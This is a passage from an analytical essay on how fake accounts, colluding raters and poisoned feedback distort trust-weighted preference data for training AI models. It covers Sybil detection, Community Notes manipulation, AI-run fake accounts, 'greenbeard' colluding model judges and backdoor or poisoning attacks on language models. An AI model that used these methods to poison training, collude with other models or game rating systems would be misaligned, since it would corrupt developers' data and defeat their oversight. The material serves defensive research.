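The number of fakes doesn't appear in this calculation. It would matter a great deal if all accounts had equal votes:

| D's group | Weight with A as the seed | Share with equal votes |
|---|---|---|
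| D alone, still trusting A | 7.5% | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| D and 1 fake | 29% | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| D and 10 fakes | 29% | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| D and 1,000 fakes | 29% | 1,001 of 1,004 (99.7%) |
| D and 10 fakes, with A also trusting D | 53% | 11 of 14 (79%) |

In the last row, A divides trust equally among B, C and D. This adds one attack edge, a link of trust from a genuine account to one that an attacker controls. D can now outvote A, B and C together, even though the 990 extra fakes in the row above gave D no more influence.

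When D adds ten fake accounts, the effective number of judges rises from 3.0 to 4.5, because the formula counts each account as a separate judge. A developer who watched only that number would think influence had become more evenly spread.

The same calculation works for a network of any size. Let H be the total score of the genuine accounts, and let φ be the share of their trust that goes to the attacker's accounts, counting each person in proportion to their score. If no seed is fake and the fakes trust only one another, then G = 0.8(φH + G), so G = 4φH. The attacker's share of all weight is

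$$\frac{G}{G+H} = \frac{4\varphi}{1+4\varphi}$$

| Share of genuine trust that goes to fakes | Attacker's share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 28.6% |
| 25% | 50% |

The factor of 4 comes from the restart probability, as it does in the bounds for PageRank and LipschiTrust. Raising that probability to 0.5 reduces the factor to 1, so misplacing 10% of genuine trust would give the attacker only 9% of the weight. But the seeds would then hold at least half of all the weight, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to learn from a broad public.

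### Searching for the border between real and fake

A developer could also try to find and remove the fakes before calculating any weights. In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this Sybil detection, as opposed to Sybil tolerance. Trust-network weighting is a form of tolerance because it tries to limit what fakes can do without identifying them.

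Network-based detection methods assume that an attacker can create unlimited links between fake identities but few links to genuine people. The network should then have a large genuine region and a fake region, joined by only a few links, called attack edges. Researchers call this sparse connection a sparse cut.

SybilGuard and SybilLimit, two early methods, look for this cut with random walks. In SybilGuard, a trusted member accepts a newcomer if a random walk from the member crosses one from the newcomer. SybilLimit uses many shorter walks and checks whether any of the member's walks ends on the same link as one of the newcomer's. Suppose a network has a million links, and the member and the newcomer each take 1,000 walks. If both are in the same well-connected region, their walks end on random links in that region, and the chance of at least one match is about 63%. More walks make a match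 almost certain. If the newcomer is fake, most of its walks end among other fakes, so a match is much less likely. SybilLimit also restricts how many newcomers a member can accept through the same link.

For this to work, the genuine region must be fast-mixing, meaning that a short random walk can end almost anywhere in it. SybilLimit makes this more likely by first deleting accounts with fewer than five links, and repeating this until no such accounts remain. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of these methods by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, found that this removed over 85% of the accounts in a network of Wikipedia editors. A developer who did the same to a network of volunteer judges might lose most of the volunteers.

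*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, introduced SybilRank, which is closer to EigenTrust. It places all the trust on seeds that staff have checked, then spreads it along friendships with no restart. If this process ran for long enough, each account's trust would depend only on its number of friends, and fakes would do as well as real accounts. SybilRank therefore stops after a limited number of rounds, before much trust has crossed the attack edges, and divides each account's trust by its number of friends. The accounts with the lowest results are the most suspicious.

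Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five genuine accounts and four fakes. After four rounds, every genuine account had more trust per friend than any fake, but after more than 50 rounds the difference had practically disappeared.

They also tested SybilRank in simulations, scoring it by the probability that it ranked a random genuine account above a random fake. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With 10,000 Facebook users, 5,000 fakes and 1,500 attack edges, SybilRank still scored about 0.7. EigenTrust's error rates were at least 20% higher than SybilRank's in most attacks. EigenTrust's restarts favor accounts near the seeds, and attackers could raise the scores of chosen fakes by adding links between them. These extra links made SybilRank more accurate, because they made the cut between fake and genuine accounts easier to detect.

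SybilRank can't replace trust weights, because it is designed to give all genuine accounts nearly the same score. It also needs mutual links such as friendships, whereas a vouch goes only one way. A developer could still run it on only the links between accounts that vouch for each other, to choose which accounts to inspect.

### When genuine people don't form one group

The biggest weakness of these methods is that genuine people form groups too. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods. Although their calculations differed, all four mainly ranked the accounts in the trusted member's own community above everyone else. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities did about as well.

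To see when this causes trouble, Viswanath and colleagues started with a network of 512 genuine accounts that had no communities. They gradually rearranged its links until it had two groups of 256 with only five links between them. At each stage, they attached 256 fake accounts through 40 links. The methods worked well at first but ended up little better than guessing, because from the position of a member of one group, the other group looked the same as the fakes.

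Across eight real networks, including Facebook friendships, scientific collaborations and Advogato's certifications, detection was also less accurate when communities were stronger, with a correlation of −0.81. The sample is small and the fakes were simulated, but the result fits the experiment in which only the communities changed.

The researchers also let the attacker choose where to place the attack edges. As they moved the same number of edges closer to the trusted member in a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, accuracy fell to the level of guessing and then well below it. At that point, the methods were accepting fakes and rejecting real students.

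Judges of AI answers would probably form communities by language, profession and politics. If all the seeds were in one community, a detection method could remove genuine people in the other communities, and their preferences would disappear from the training data. EigenTrust has a milder version of this problem because it gives distant communities little weight.

Placing seeds in every community helps. In Cao and colleagues' simulations with five communities, SybilRank, EigenTrust and a community-finding algorithm all performed better with 50 seeds spread evenly than with all 50 in the central community. But someone has to find the communities and check that the seeds in each are genuine. Alvisi and colleagues add that a single seed next to the fake region might raise many fakes to the top of a combined ranking.

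They propose the more modest goal of identifying a group of trustworthy accounts around a known honest one and leaving the rest undecided. Their preferred method is a random walk that restarts at the known honest account, as in EigenTrust with one seed, except that it divides each account's score by its number of links. On a Facebook network, this method did about as well when attack edges equaled 5% of the genuine links as SybilLimit did at 1%. This approach suits finding some reliable judges, but it would be a poor way to decide who counts as a member of the public.

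### What fakes did on Renren and Tuenti

Real attackers often don't build the separate cluster of linked fake accounts that these methods look for. Yang, Wilson and colleagues, in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), studied about 660,000 fake accounts banned by Renren, then China's largest social network. About 80% of them had no link to any other fake account.

The fakes sent friend requests to strangers, especially popular users, and genuine users accepted 26% of the requests. Requests from genuine users were accepted 79% of the time. Most fakes had complete profiles with attractive photographs, and 77% presented themselves as women, compared with 47% of all users. Attackers could buy software to run such accounts, and one program cost $37.

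Even the fakes that were linked to one another were mostly linked by accident. The largest connected group had 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million attack edges. That is about 155 attack edges per fake and 73 per link between fakes. Yang and colleagues checked the order in which 1,000 of these accounts had made friends and found that links to other fakes appeared at almost random points. The software looked for popular accounts and sometimes found other successful fakes, which accepted nearly every request.

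Alvisi and colleagues simulated an attack like the one on Renren, using a Facebook network, and ran five detection methods against it. The methods scored between 0.34 and 0.49, where random guessing scores 0.5, so all five ranked fakes above genuine users more often than not. The researchers' preferred method scored 0.37.

Renren had more success with simple checks on behavior. Yang and colleagues flagged accounts that sent many requests, had fewer than half of them accepted, and had friends who were rarely friends with one another. These checks caught 98.7% of 1,000 known fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 genuine users. Alvisi and colleagues note that an attacker could get around the acceptance check by having fakes accept one another's requests. But if strangers accept only 10% of requests, each fake would need at least seven links to other fakes for every attack edge. Those links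 would create the kind of separate region that network methods can detect, so the two defenses work better together.

SybilRank did much better in a trial at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, than the Renren evidence suggests. Cao and colleagues ran it on an August 2011 snapshot of 11 million users and 1.4 billion friendships. They inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. Samples suggested that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. Only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's staff checked after users' abuse reports were fake. The researchers estimated that finding 180,000 fakes would take 570 hours of work with SybilRank, compared with 10,300 hours with reports.

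One likely reason for the difference is that people could join Tuenti only by invitation, so every new fake had a link to whoever invited it. The inviter may often have been another fake, which would fit the dense links Cao and colleagues found among Tuenti's fakes.

The Tuenti trial also doesn't show how many fakes SybilRank missed, and Tuenti kept its estimate of the total confidential. Just above the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes dropped from 90% to about 50% and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to fakes that had befriended many genuine users.

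The fake accounts that detection misses matter most in trust-network weighting. A fake account with many genuine friends has the most attack edges (links between fake and genuine accounts), so it might get a lot of weight while looking like an ordinary user. Removing a fake that no genuine person trusts changes little, because it already gets almost no weight.

A later system, Íntegro, tries to reduce this problem by predicting which genuine users are likely to befriend fakes and limiting the trust that passes through them. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti its precision was up to ten times SybilRank's, and that the predictions only had to be better than random. An AI developer could use the same idea to discount vouches from people who vouch carelessly. The developer would need past examples of people who had vouched for fakes, and the method might penalise people who are just welcoming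 to newcomers.

Friendships on Renren and Tuenti are weaker evidence of trust than vouches, because accepting a friend request takes no effort and implies little about the other person. People might therefore vouch for strangers much less often than Renren users accepted strangers' friend requests. But the fake Richard Stallman on Advogato showed that people can be careless even when asked to vouch for someone.

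### Fakes run by AI models

These defenses date from when running a convincing fake account took human work. Cao and colleagues say they designed SybilRank for large attacks with fakes that are cheap to create and maintain, "and are thus unable to befriend many real users". Language models weaken that inference because they can now hold conversations through cheap accounts.

An experiment on Reddit shows that such accounts can win credit from real people. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-written accounts for several months on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. By the time the experiment became public in April 2025, the accounts had posted more than a thousand comments and received more than a hundred "deltas", which members award to comments that changed their view. Some of the accounts had invented personal histories. A delta endorses an argument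 rather than the person who made it, but each one would have been an attack edge in a trust network built from records of whom people find persuasive.

Paid surveys face a similar problem. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College reported in November 2025 that an AI agent he had built to answer surveys passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. The agent adjusted its answers to match the age and education of an assigned persona. Laboratories that collect preference data also hire people online and screen them with test questions. A language model may pass those tests more reliably than a tired person, and the developer would be paying the attacker for each comparison.

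AI-run judges could distort the data even if nobody meant any harm. A contractor might open ten accounts just to earn more and use one model to answer for all of them. The nine AI judges in Kohli's tests were worth only about two independent votes, and ten copies of one model would probably be worth even less.

The Renren figures give a rough idea of how much AI could reduce the effort of creating an attack edge. Fakes had 26% of their requests accepted, so they had to send about four for each new link. If an AI-run account matched genuine users' 79% acceptance rate, it would need about 1.3. The higher acceptance rate alone would therefore reduce the effort only about threefold.

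The savings on labor are probably much larger. To earn a vouch from a careful member, a person might have to spend weeks in a community, answering questions and getting to know people. A language model can do this under thousands of names at once. It can also send requests slowly and approach people who already know one another, which would defeat the checks that worked on Renren. The cost of an attack edge then depends mostly on the price of running the model and on how many accounts the website detects.

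Vouches that require people to have met in person, or to have a record of working together, would remain harder to fake. So would proof of personhood, which checks that each account belongs to a different human. Such requirements would also exclude real people who have few contacts or want to stay anonymous.

Attack edges can become easier to obtain without any visible change in the trust scores. If an attacker obtained five times as many, and the share of genuine trust going to fakes rose from 1% to 5%, the attacker's share of the weight would rise from 3.8% to 16.7%. A developer could estimate the danger by running some AI-controlled accounts of its own, with the community's consent, and counting the vouches they receive. Researchers have run a similar test on Facebook. According to Cao and colleagues, Facebook's automated defenses detected only 20% of the fakes, and users had already flagged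 almost all of the detected accounts.

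## Collusion among real accounts

Ten people who agree to vouch only for one another can gain as much weight as one person with ten accounts, and they are harder to stop. Each is a separate person, so proof of personhood and vetted email addresses don't help. Each can earn trust honestly for months before misusing it. They can also look just like ten friends who sincerely trust one another.

In the four-person network, B and C can take control without creating any accounts. A is the seed and trusts them equally. Together they start with 45.3% of the weight, so the gentle answer they prefer loses to the blunt one. They then agree to trust only each other. Each now receives 40% of A's score plus 80% of the other's, which gives each of them twice A's score. B and C together now have 80% of the weight, A has 20%, and D has none. The gentle answer wins, although A still trusts the same people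 and nobody has changed their mind about the poem.

### Mutual endorsement

In a larger network, the gain depends on how much trust the group already receives. Suppose 10% of everyone else's trust goes to a group that contains no seeds. If the group's members also give 10% of their trust to the group, it has 8% of the weight. If they trust only one another, it has 28.6%, the same as an attacker with fake accounts would get from that amount of outside trust. A group that wants to avoid attention might keep only half its trust inside, which would give it 11.8%.

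Solidago's algorithm, LipschiTrust, resists small rings much better. If B and C vouch only for each other, B's score rises from 0.093 to 0.105 and C's hardly changes, because the sink absorbs five sixths of the trust each of them passes on. But the sink takes a smaller share from people who vouch for many accounts, so larger rings gain more. Mutual vouching multiplies the trust a pair receives from outside by about 1.15 and the trust a ring of 50 receives by about 3.6, though no member's score can exceed 1.

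A link farm is the web equivalent of such a ring. It is a set of pages that link to one another and to a page their owner wants to promote. *Centrality measures and thermodynamic formalism for complex networks* (2007) describes an experiment in which a farm of 100 pages lifted a page from about 200,000th place to 29,173rd by PageRank. The same farm lifted the page to 627th on an alternative measure the paper studied, so a farm's effect depends heavily on the formula. The original PageRank has no built-in defense against link farming, according to *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022). Fixed seeds would make a farm of new pages useless, but a ring of established pages, or of people whom others already trust, would still work.

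*Endorsement Deduction and Ranking in Social Networks* (2015) tests a possible defense for networks where people endorse one another's professional skills. The method infers extra endorsements for a skill from endorsements for related skills, then runs PageRank for that skill. In a simulation, this lowered the rank of the leader of a "spam alliance". According to the paper, the alliance was rather weak, and a stronger one might eventually defeat the method too.

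Voting rings, whose members upvote one another, have troubled Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Users earn reputation points when others upvote their posts, and with enough points they gain many of the moderators' tools. For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues read 1,697 posts from the boards where users discuss how the site is run. They found 74 that described ways of cheating, and sorted the methods into six types. Voting rings came up most often, but the researchers had found the posts by searching for "voting ring", so this doesn't show that rings are more common than other frauds.

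In one case, a group that appeared to be students from a single university created dozens of accounts, asked terrible questions, answered them with mostly plagiarised text and upvoted everything. Other users tried to lower someone else's reputation, for example by downvoting a person who had criticised their posts. Such attacks would work in a trust network only if the algorithm counted distrust.

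Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also built two detectors. One looks for isolated groups whose members often answer one another's questions and do so unusually fast, always accept one another's answers, or post nearly identical material. The other looks for sudden jumps in a user's points. Stack Overflow had already taken points from about 60–80% of the users the detectors flagged, so most of the flags seem justified. The figure doesn't show how many rings the detectors miss. The site had often taken points from only one or two members of a suspicious group.

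Moderators can find it hard to decide on a punishment, because people in a ring may also do good work. One moderator deleted an account that had contributed little apart from coordinated votes. Its owner's friends had contributed more, so they got a strong warning and the site's staff cancelled their votes. An AI developer might find that a judge who submits thousands of careful comparisons also trades vouches with colleagues. It would probably be best to cancel the vouches and keep the comparisons, as long as the comparisons show no sign of coordination.

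### Bought endorsements and patient accounts

People can also sell their endorsements. On GitHub, the main website for open-source software, users give stars to projects they like, and many developers and investors treat star counts as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes three dishonest ways to get stars, all of which break GitHub's rules. Merchants sell them, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Developers join exchanges where they star one another's projects. Some projects offer gifts to anyone who stars them. The merchants often use automated accounts, but the exchanges and gifts involve real people with real accounts.

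The researchers searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was "lockstep" behavior, in which a group of at least 50 accounts starred the same ten or more projects, and at least 25 of them starred each project within the same 30 days. The two patterns accounted for 6.0 million suspected fake stars, most of them from lockstep groups. The problem peaked in July 2024, when 16.7% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month appeared to have run a fake-star campaign.

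In a test against a known malware campaign, the search found 81% of its projects and 76% of its accounts. By January 2025, 57% of the accounts the researchers had linked to fake campaigns no longer existed, compared with 3.5% of ordinary accounts. Some suspects may be innocent, and the researchers warn that the patterns alone don't justify punishing anyone.

Projects that bought stars gained little lasting attention. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but about 0.04% fewer from then on. These are correlations, and the later decline may occur because owners who buy stars neglect their projects. Bought vouches would probably be a better investment, because they raise the buyer's weight directly, while bought stars help only if they get real people interested.

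He and colleagues suggest that GitHub could give more weight to stars from active or authentic users, or from developers who actually use the software. This is close to trust-network weighting, but their data show a difficulty with it. About 15% of the accounts in fake campaigns looked fairly realistic, with projects and code of their own, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether they were real. Accounts in lockstep groups also tended to stay active for about as long as ordinary ones. If stars from established accounts counted for more, merchants could charge more for them, and honest developers would have more reason to sell theirs.

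An attacker can defeat any score based on past behavior by behaving well until the score is high. In their study of fake GitHub stars, He and colleagues mention the 2024 attack on xz, a compression tool used on many Linux systems, as an example of complex social engineering. The attacker did useful work on the project for about two years, became one of its maintainers and then added a backdoor. They found no evidence that anyone had used fake stars for an attack like this. A judge of AI answers could do the same by submitting honest comparisons until their account had enough weight to affect training. This judge would be more dangerous than the spies in EigenTrust's simulations. Those spies vouched for malicious peers but never served bad files themselves, while the judge could both vouch for accomplices and submit hostile comparisons.

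Lockstep behavior would be harder to recognize in preference data than on GitHub. GitHub has hundreds of millions of projects, so 50 strangers are unlikely to pick the same ten in the same month. If an AI developer chooses which answers people compare, honest judges will often see the same pairs and agree about them. Coordination would show up only on pairs where honest judges disagree, or in who vouches for whom.

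### Judges that favor their own kind

AI models can collude as judges too, even when they don't know whose answers they are judging. A developer could make its model put a secret signal in its answers and prefer any answer that contains the signal. *EigenBench* includes a test of this "Greenbeard effect", named after a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one.

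At the start of the experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini played three ordinary characters: a neutral assistant, a corporate one and a Taoist. The researchers then added one to five identical greenbeards, which they instructed to use the word "plebeian" and to prefer answers that used it. The greenbeards' scores rose rapidly as their number grew.

The researchers report that the three original characters' scores hardly changed, even when greenbeards were in the majority. But the chart adjusts those three scores to a common average, so it mainly shows that the characters kept their positions relative to one another, not how much of the total trust they lost. The greenbeards didn't always follow the instruction to prefer their own kind, and the researchers expect that a more forceful prompt would make greenbeards dominate the ranking once they became a majority.

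The experiment shows that hiding names isn't enough to prevent collusion, but not that models collude spontaneously, because someone told these models to do it. Human judges could also use a signal, such as an agreed phrase in the posts that other members read to decide whom to trust.

### How Community Notes rewards agreement across camps

Community Notes, on the social network X, is probably the largest system in which raters must earn their standing. Contributors write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. By June 2025, the public data included 133 million ratings from about 1.15 million people. Meta uses the same core method, and TikTok and Google run similar programs.

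If a simple majority decided which notes to show, the larger political camp could always win. X instead looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. Its algorithm records a rating as 1, 0.5 or 0 and predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. The position of the rater on a scale of viewpoints is f_u, and the position of the note is f_n. The algorithm infers these positions from the ratings alone, and the scale usually matches political orientation. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. This technique is a form of matrix factorisation, which approximates a large, mostly empty table of ratings using a few numbers for each row and column.

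The computer chooses the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{u,n} \Big[e_{un}^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2)\Big]$$

where the sum covers all recorded ratings and e_un is the gap between the actual rating and the predicted one. Because the penalty on i is five times as heavy as the penalty on f, the algorithm explains a note's support by shared viewpoints wherever it can. To get a high score, a note needs support that viewpoints don't explain.

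For a single note, this is like fitting a straight line to a chart with the raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The slope of the line is f_n. The note's score is the line's height at the middle of the viewpoint scale, minus μ and the raters' usual leniency. The next table compares two notes with 100 raters each, ignoring the penalties and assuming that μ and leniency add up to 0.3.

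| | 10 raters at −0.5 | 90 raters at +0.5 | Overall approval | Height in the middle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0% find it helpful | 100% find it helpful | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bridging note | 80% find it helpful | 80% find it helpful | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

X's main condition for showing a note is a score above 0.40, so the bridging note passes and the more popular partisan note fails. Another 900 supporters at +0.5 wouldn't help the partisan note in this simplified version.

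Raters can also lose their influence. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain that the algorithm removes all ratings from anyone whose ratings match the outcome less than two thirds of the time. In effect, this gives each rater a weight of zero or one. Raters earn their standing by agreeing with the result, as in Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic's voting method, rather than through vouches from other raters, so the limits that Ruderman and *Solidago* proved for vouches don't apply.

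### Suppressing notes

Truong and colleagues tested X's published code on simulated ratings, which let them decide in advance which notes were truly helpful. Each dataset had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and the number of ratings per note and per rater followed the pattern in X's real data. Even with honest, unpolarised raters, the algorithm left 30–40% of the helpful notes unpublished.

They then added hostile raters, who behaved normally on unhelpful notes but marked down helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. In another set of simulations, the hostile raters marked down only helpful notes from one side of the viewpoint scale. When they made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm published around 1% of that side's notes, down from around 20%. The other side's notes were unaffected.

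Polarisation made suppressing notes easier. Between 5% and 19% of raters were enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how divided the raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side.

The filter on raters worked well while hostile raters were rare, but stopped working when they reached about 12%. By then they had changed the outcomes that the filter checks raters against, so they no longer looked unreliable. A score based on agreement can fail this way long before attackers are a majority. The high threshold for showing a note probably contributes, because a few hostile ratings can keep a good note below it and make the honest raters look wrong.

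On X in 2025, 5% of all raters would have been nearly 58,000 people, which would be a large conspiracy. But the simulated raters received their notes at random, whereas real contributors can choose what to rate. A small group could concentrate on a few notes and make up a large share of those notes' raters.

One group seems to have done this during Britain's 2024 election. The publication Indicator identified five accounts that worked together to remove corrective notes from posts by the Conservative Party, its candidates and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. The group voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the 84 posts it targeted, and often submitted its own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words.

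An unusually high proportion of the visible notes on those posts later disappeared. Indicator says the group appears to have caused this, and that the case may be the first documented systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts. The group didn't always succeed, and some of its objections to the notes were correct. Notes about politicians during an election may also lose support more often than other notes even without manipulation, so the five accounts' exact effect is uncertain.

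### Manufacturing agreement

Colluders can also try to get a poor note published. To do this, they need to look like people who usually disagree. The algorithm infers people's viewpoints only from their ratings, so members of a group can rate other notes as if they belonged to different camps, and later support the same note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, call the result synthetic consensus. In their simulation, 100 accounts spread themselves across most of the viewpoint scale after rating 100 notes each.

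They then used real data from X to estimate how many recent notes a group could lift above 0.40 with fewer than ten additional ratings. The answer depends on which viewpoints the group's accounts can imitate:

| Notes that start with a score below | Viewpoints the simulated accounts reached | Full range of real raters' viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (clearly unhelpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
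| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure is 10.7%, but 7.0% is closer to what its simulated attackers could do. With either figure, almost all the vulnerable notes were already in the middling range. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be promoted with so little effort.

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note is at −0.5 and likes it, and then someone at −1 dislikes it. The best-fitting line becomes steeper, so its height in the middle of the scale goes up. Fageot and colleagues warned of the same problem in models that learn from comparisons, where a vote for an answer can lower its score.

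The estimated cost of manipulating one note was $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone plans, because X requires contributors to verify a phone number. Ten friends who already have their own phones could do it for almost nothing.

These results apply to the core algorithm, but X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, and a group is easier to detect if it attacks many notes. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale, but a group that has spread out across the viewpoints already meets this condition. A note that gets through will attract more ratings once it is visible, and may then lose its status.

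X has added a defense called population sample filtering. X already asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need attention. It now calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone, and doesn't show the note if the two scores differ too much. Colluders can still rate any note, but they can't choose which of them X will ask. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000. This figure comes from the paper's cost model, not a test against real attackers. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes and a fifth was an intern there, so independent tests would be useful.

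An AI developer can get similar protection by deciding at random who judges which answers. Laboratories that pay contractors can easily do this, but a public website where people write their own prompts can't. Random assignment protects only individual comparisons, however. Colluders who want a model to speak more favorably of a certain company can choose the answer that is kinder to it whenever the company comes up, without needing to see any particular pair of answers.

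### Training language models on the ratings

Community Notes ratings could become preference data. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate the notes. The models would then learn from the ratings, a process the researchers call reinforcement learning from community feedback.

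The proposed reward model predicts how different types of users would rate a note. These predictions are combined into an expected helpfulness score, i_n, which serves as the reward for training the language model. The language model would have to write notes that people with opposing views both find helpful, whereas ordinary RLHF can reward an answer for pleasing a majority of the judges.

This works better for some questions than for others. Two political camps may well agree that a note cites a reliable source. But if half the judges want blunt criticism of a poem and half want gentle criticism, neither answer has support from both groups. The model would learn to give a third answer that both groups can accept, which might be better or might just be vague. Li and colleagues warn that models could settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggest also rewarding notes that try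 something new.

They also warn that a model could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Raters don't always check sources, and a capable model could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. This could happen without collusion, because training would push the model toward whatever raters find helpful. The researchers suggest giving raters AI assistants that argue for and against each note. Too many AI-written notes could also leave too few raters for each one, which would make it easier for a small group to decide the outcome.

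Collusion could do more lasting damage to a trained model than to X. If a group gets a misleading note published, X can remove it when more ratings arrive, but a reward model trained in the meantime would keep applying what it had learned to other notes. Accounts that pretended to belong to a camp would also give the model a false picture of what that camp finds helpful. A developer could reduce this risk by training only on notes more than two weeks old, whose status X has locked, and by leaving out ratings that X's safeguards had rejected. Some manipulated ratings would still get through, and the harm would depend on how many hostile examples it takes to change a model.

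## How little hostile feedback can change a model

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what an attacker can do with only the access of an ordinary chatbot user. The attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, but couldn't write the answers or change the training data in any other way. So the attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gave a thumbs-up when it chose the false one. The randomness matters because ratings can only reinforce an answer the model sometimes gives, and they teach it little if it always gives that answer.

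The researchers simulated such ratings for Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They trained it with KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than comparisons. Of the 2,000 ratings, 200 were hostile and supported the claim that an invented animal exists. The model picked the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the target question. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

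Another experiment used false headlines about financial markets. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any hostile ratings.

The results were mostly much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The table shows how often it gave the attacker's answer when 200 of 2,000 training examples were hostile:

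| Attack | Training method | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 65% | almost never |
| Invented animal | Direct preference optimisation | about 11% | 5% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| False claims, attacker also writes the answers | KTO | 97% | 93% |

Open-ended answers about the invented animal and the false headlines stayed correct even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were hostile. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 were hostile, 16% of the answers were false. Insecure code was easier to promote, perhaps because the model could already write it and only had to do so more often. The effect was far smaller under direct preference optimisation (DPO) than under KTO, according to Hillel and colleagues' own figures, although they describe the two as comparable.

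However, DPO is not safe in general. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used it to train 22 models on data in which they had rewritten 3% of the preferred answers to mention a certain brand or political topic. They also added a trigger phrase to the prompt of each rewritten example, meant to set off the behavior later. The trigger raised the rate of such mentions by between under 1 and over 80 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably safer. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on a small model that handles images and text succeeded about 80% of the time on one task with 8% of the data poisoned. Attackers who can write answers are evidently more dangerous than those who can only rate them. Most judges can only rate answers, unless the developer also pays them to write examples.

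### Number or share

For some attacks, the number of hostile examples matters far more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, a kind of hidden behavior called a backdoor. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

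Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models on 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 hostile examples to learn to switch into German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set. The equations they fitted to these results imply that a hundredfold increase in clean data raises the number of hostile examples needed by only three to five.

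However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of preference pairs attackers must add to an existing dataset to mislead the model grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

These findings are compatible if an attack's success depends on whether honest data contradict it. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to remove the backdoor. Hillel and colleagues explain their own results similarly, saying that the honest ratings were mostly about other things and so couldn't cancel the hostile ones.

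An average behaves in the opposite way, because every honest rating pulls against every hostile one. Suppose a website keeps a running average, honest ratings have a mean of μ, and a share ε of all ratings comes from attackers who always submit z. The average settles around

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu + \varepsilon z$$

If 1% of ratings are hostile, the average rating moves 1% of the way from the honest average, μ, to the hostile value, z, whether there are a thousand ratings or a billion. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on the damage from attackers who watch a model learn and adapt to it. These limits depend on the share of poisoned data, but have been worked out only for averages and simple linear classifiers.

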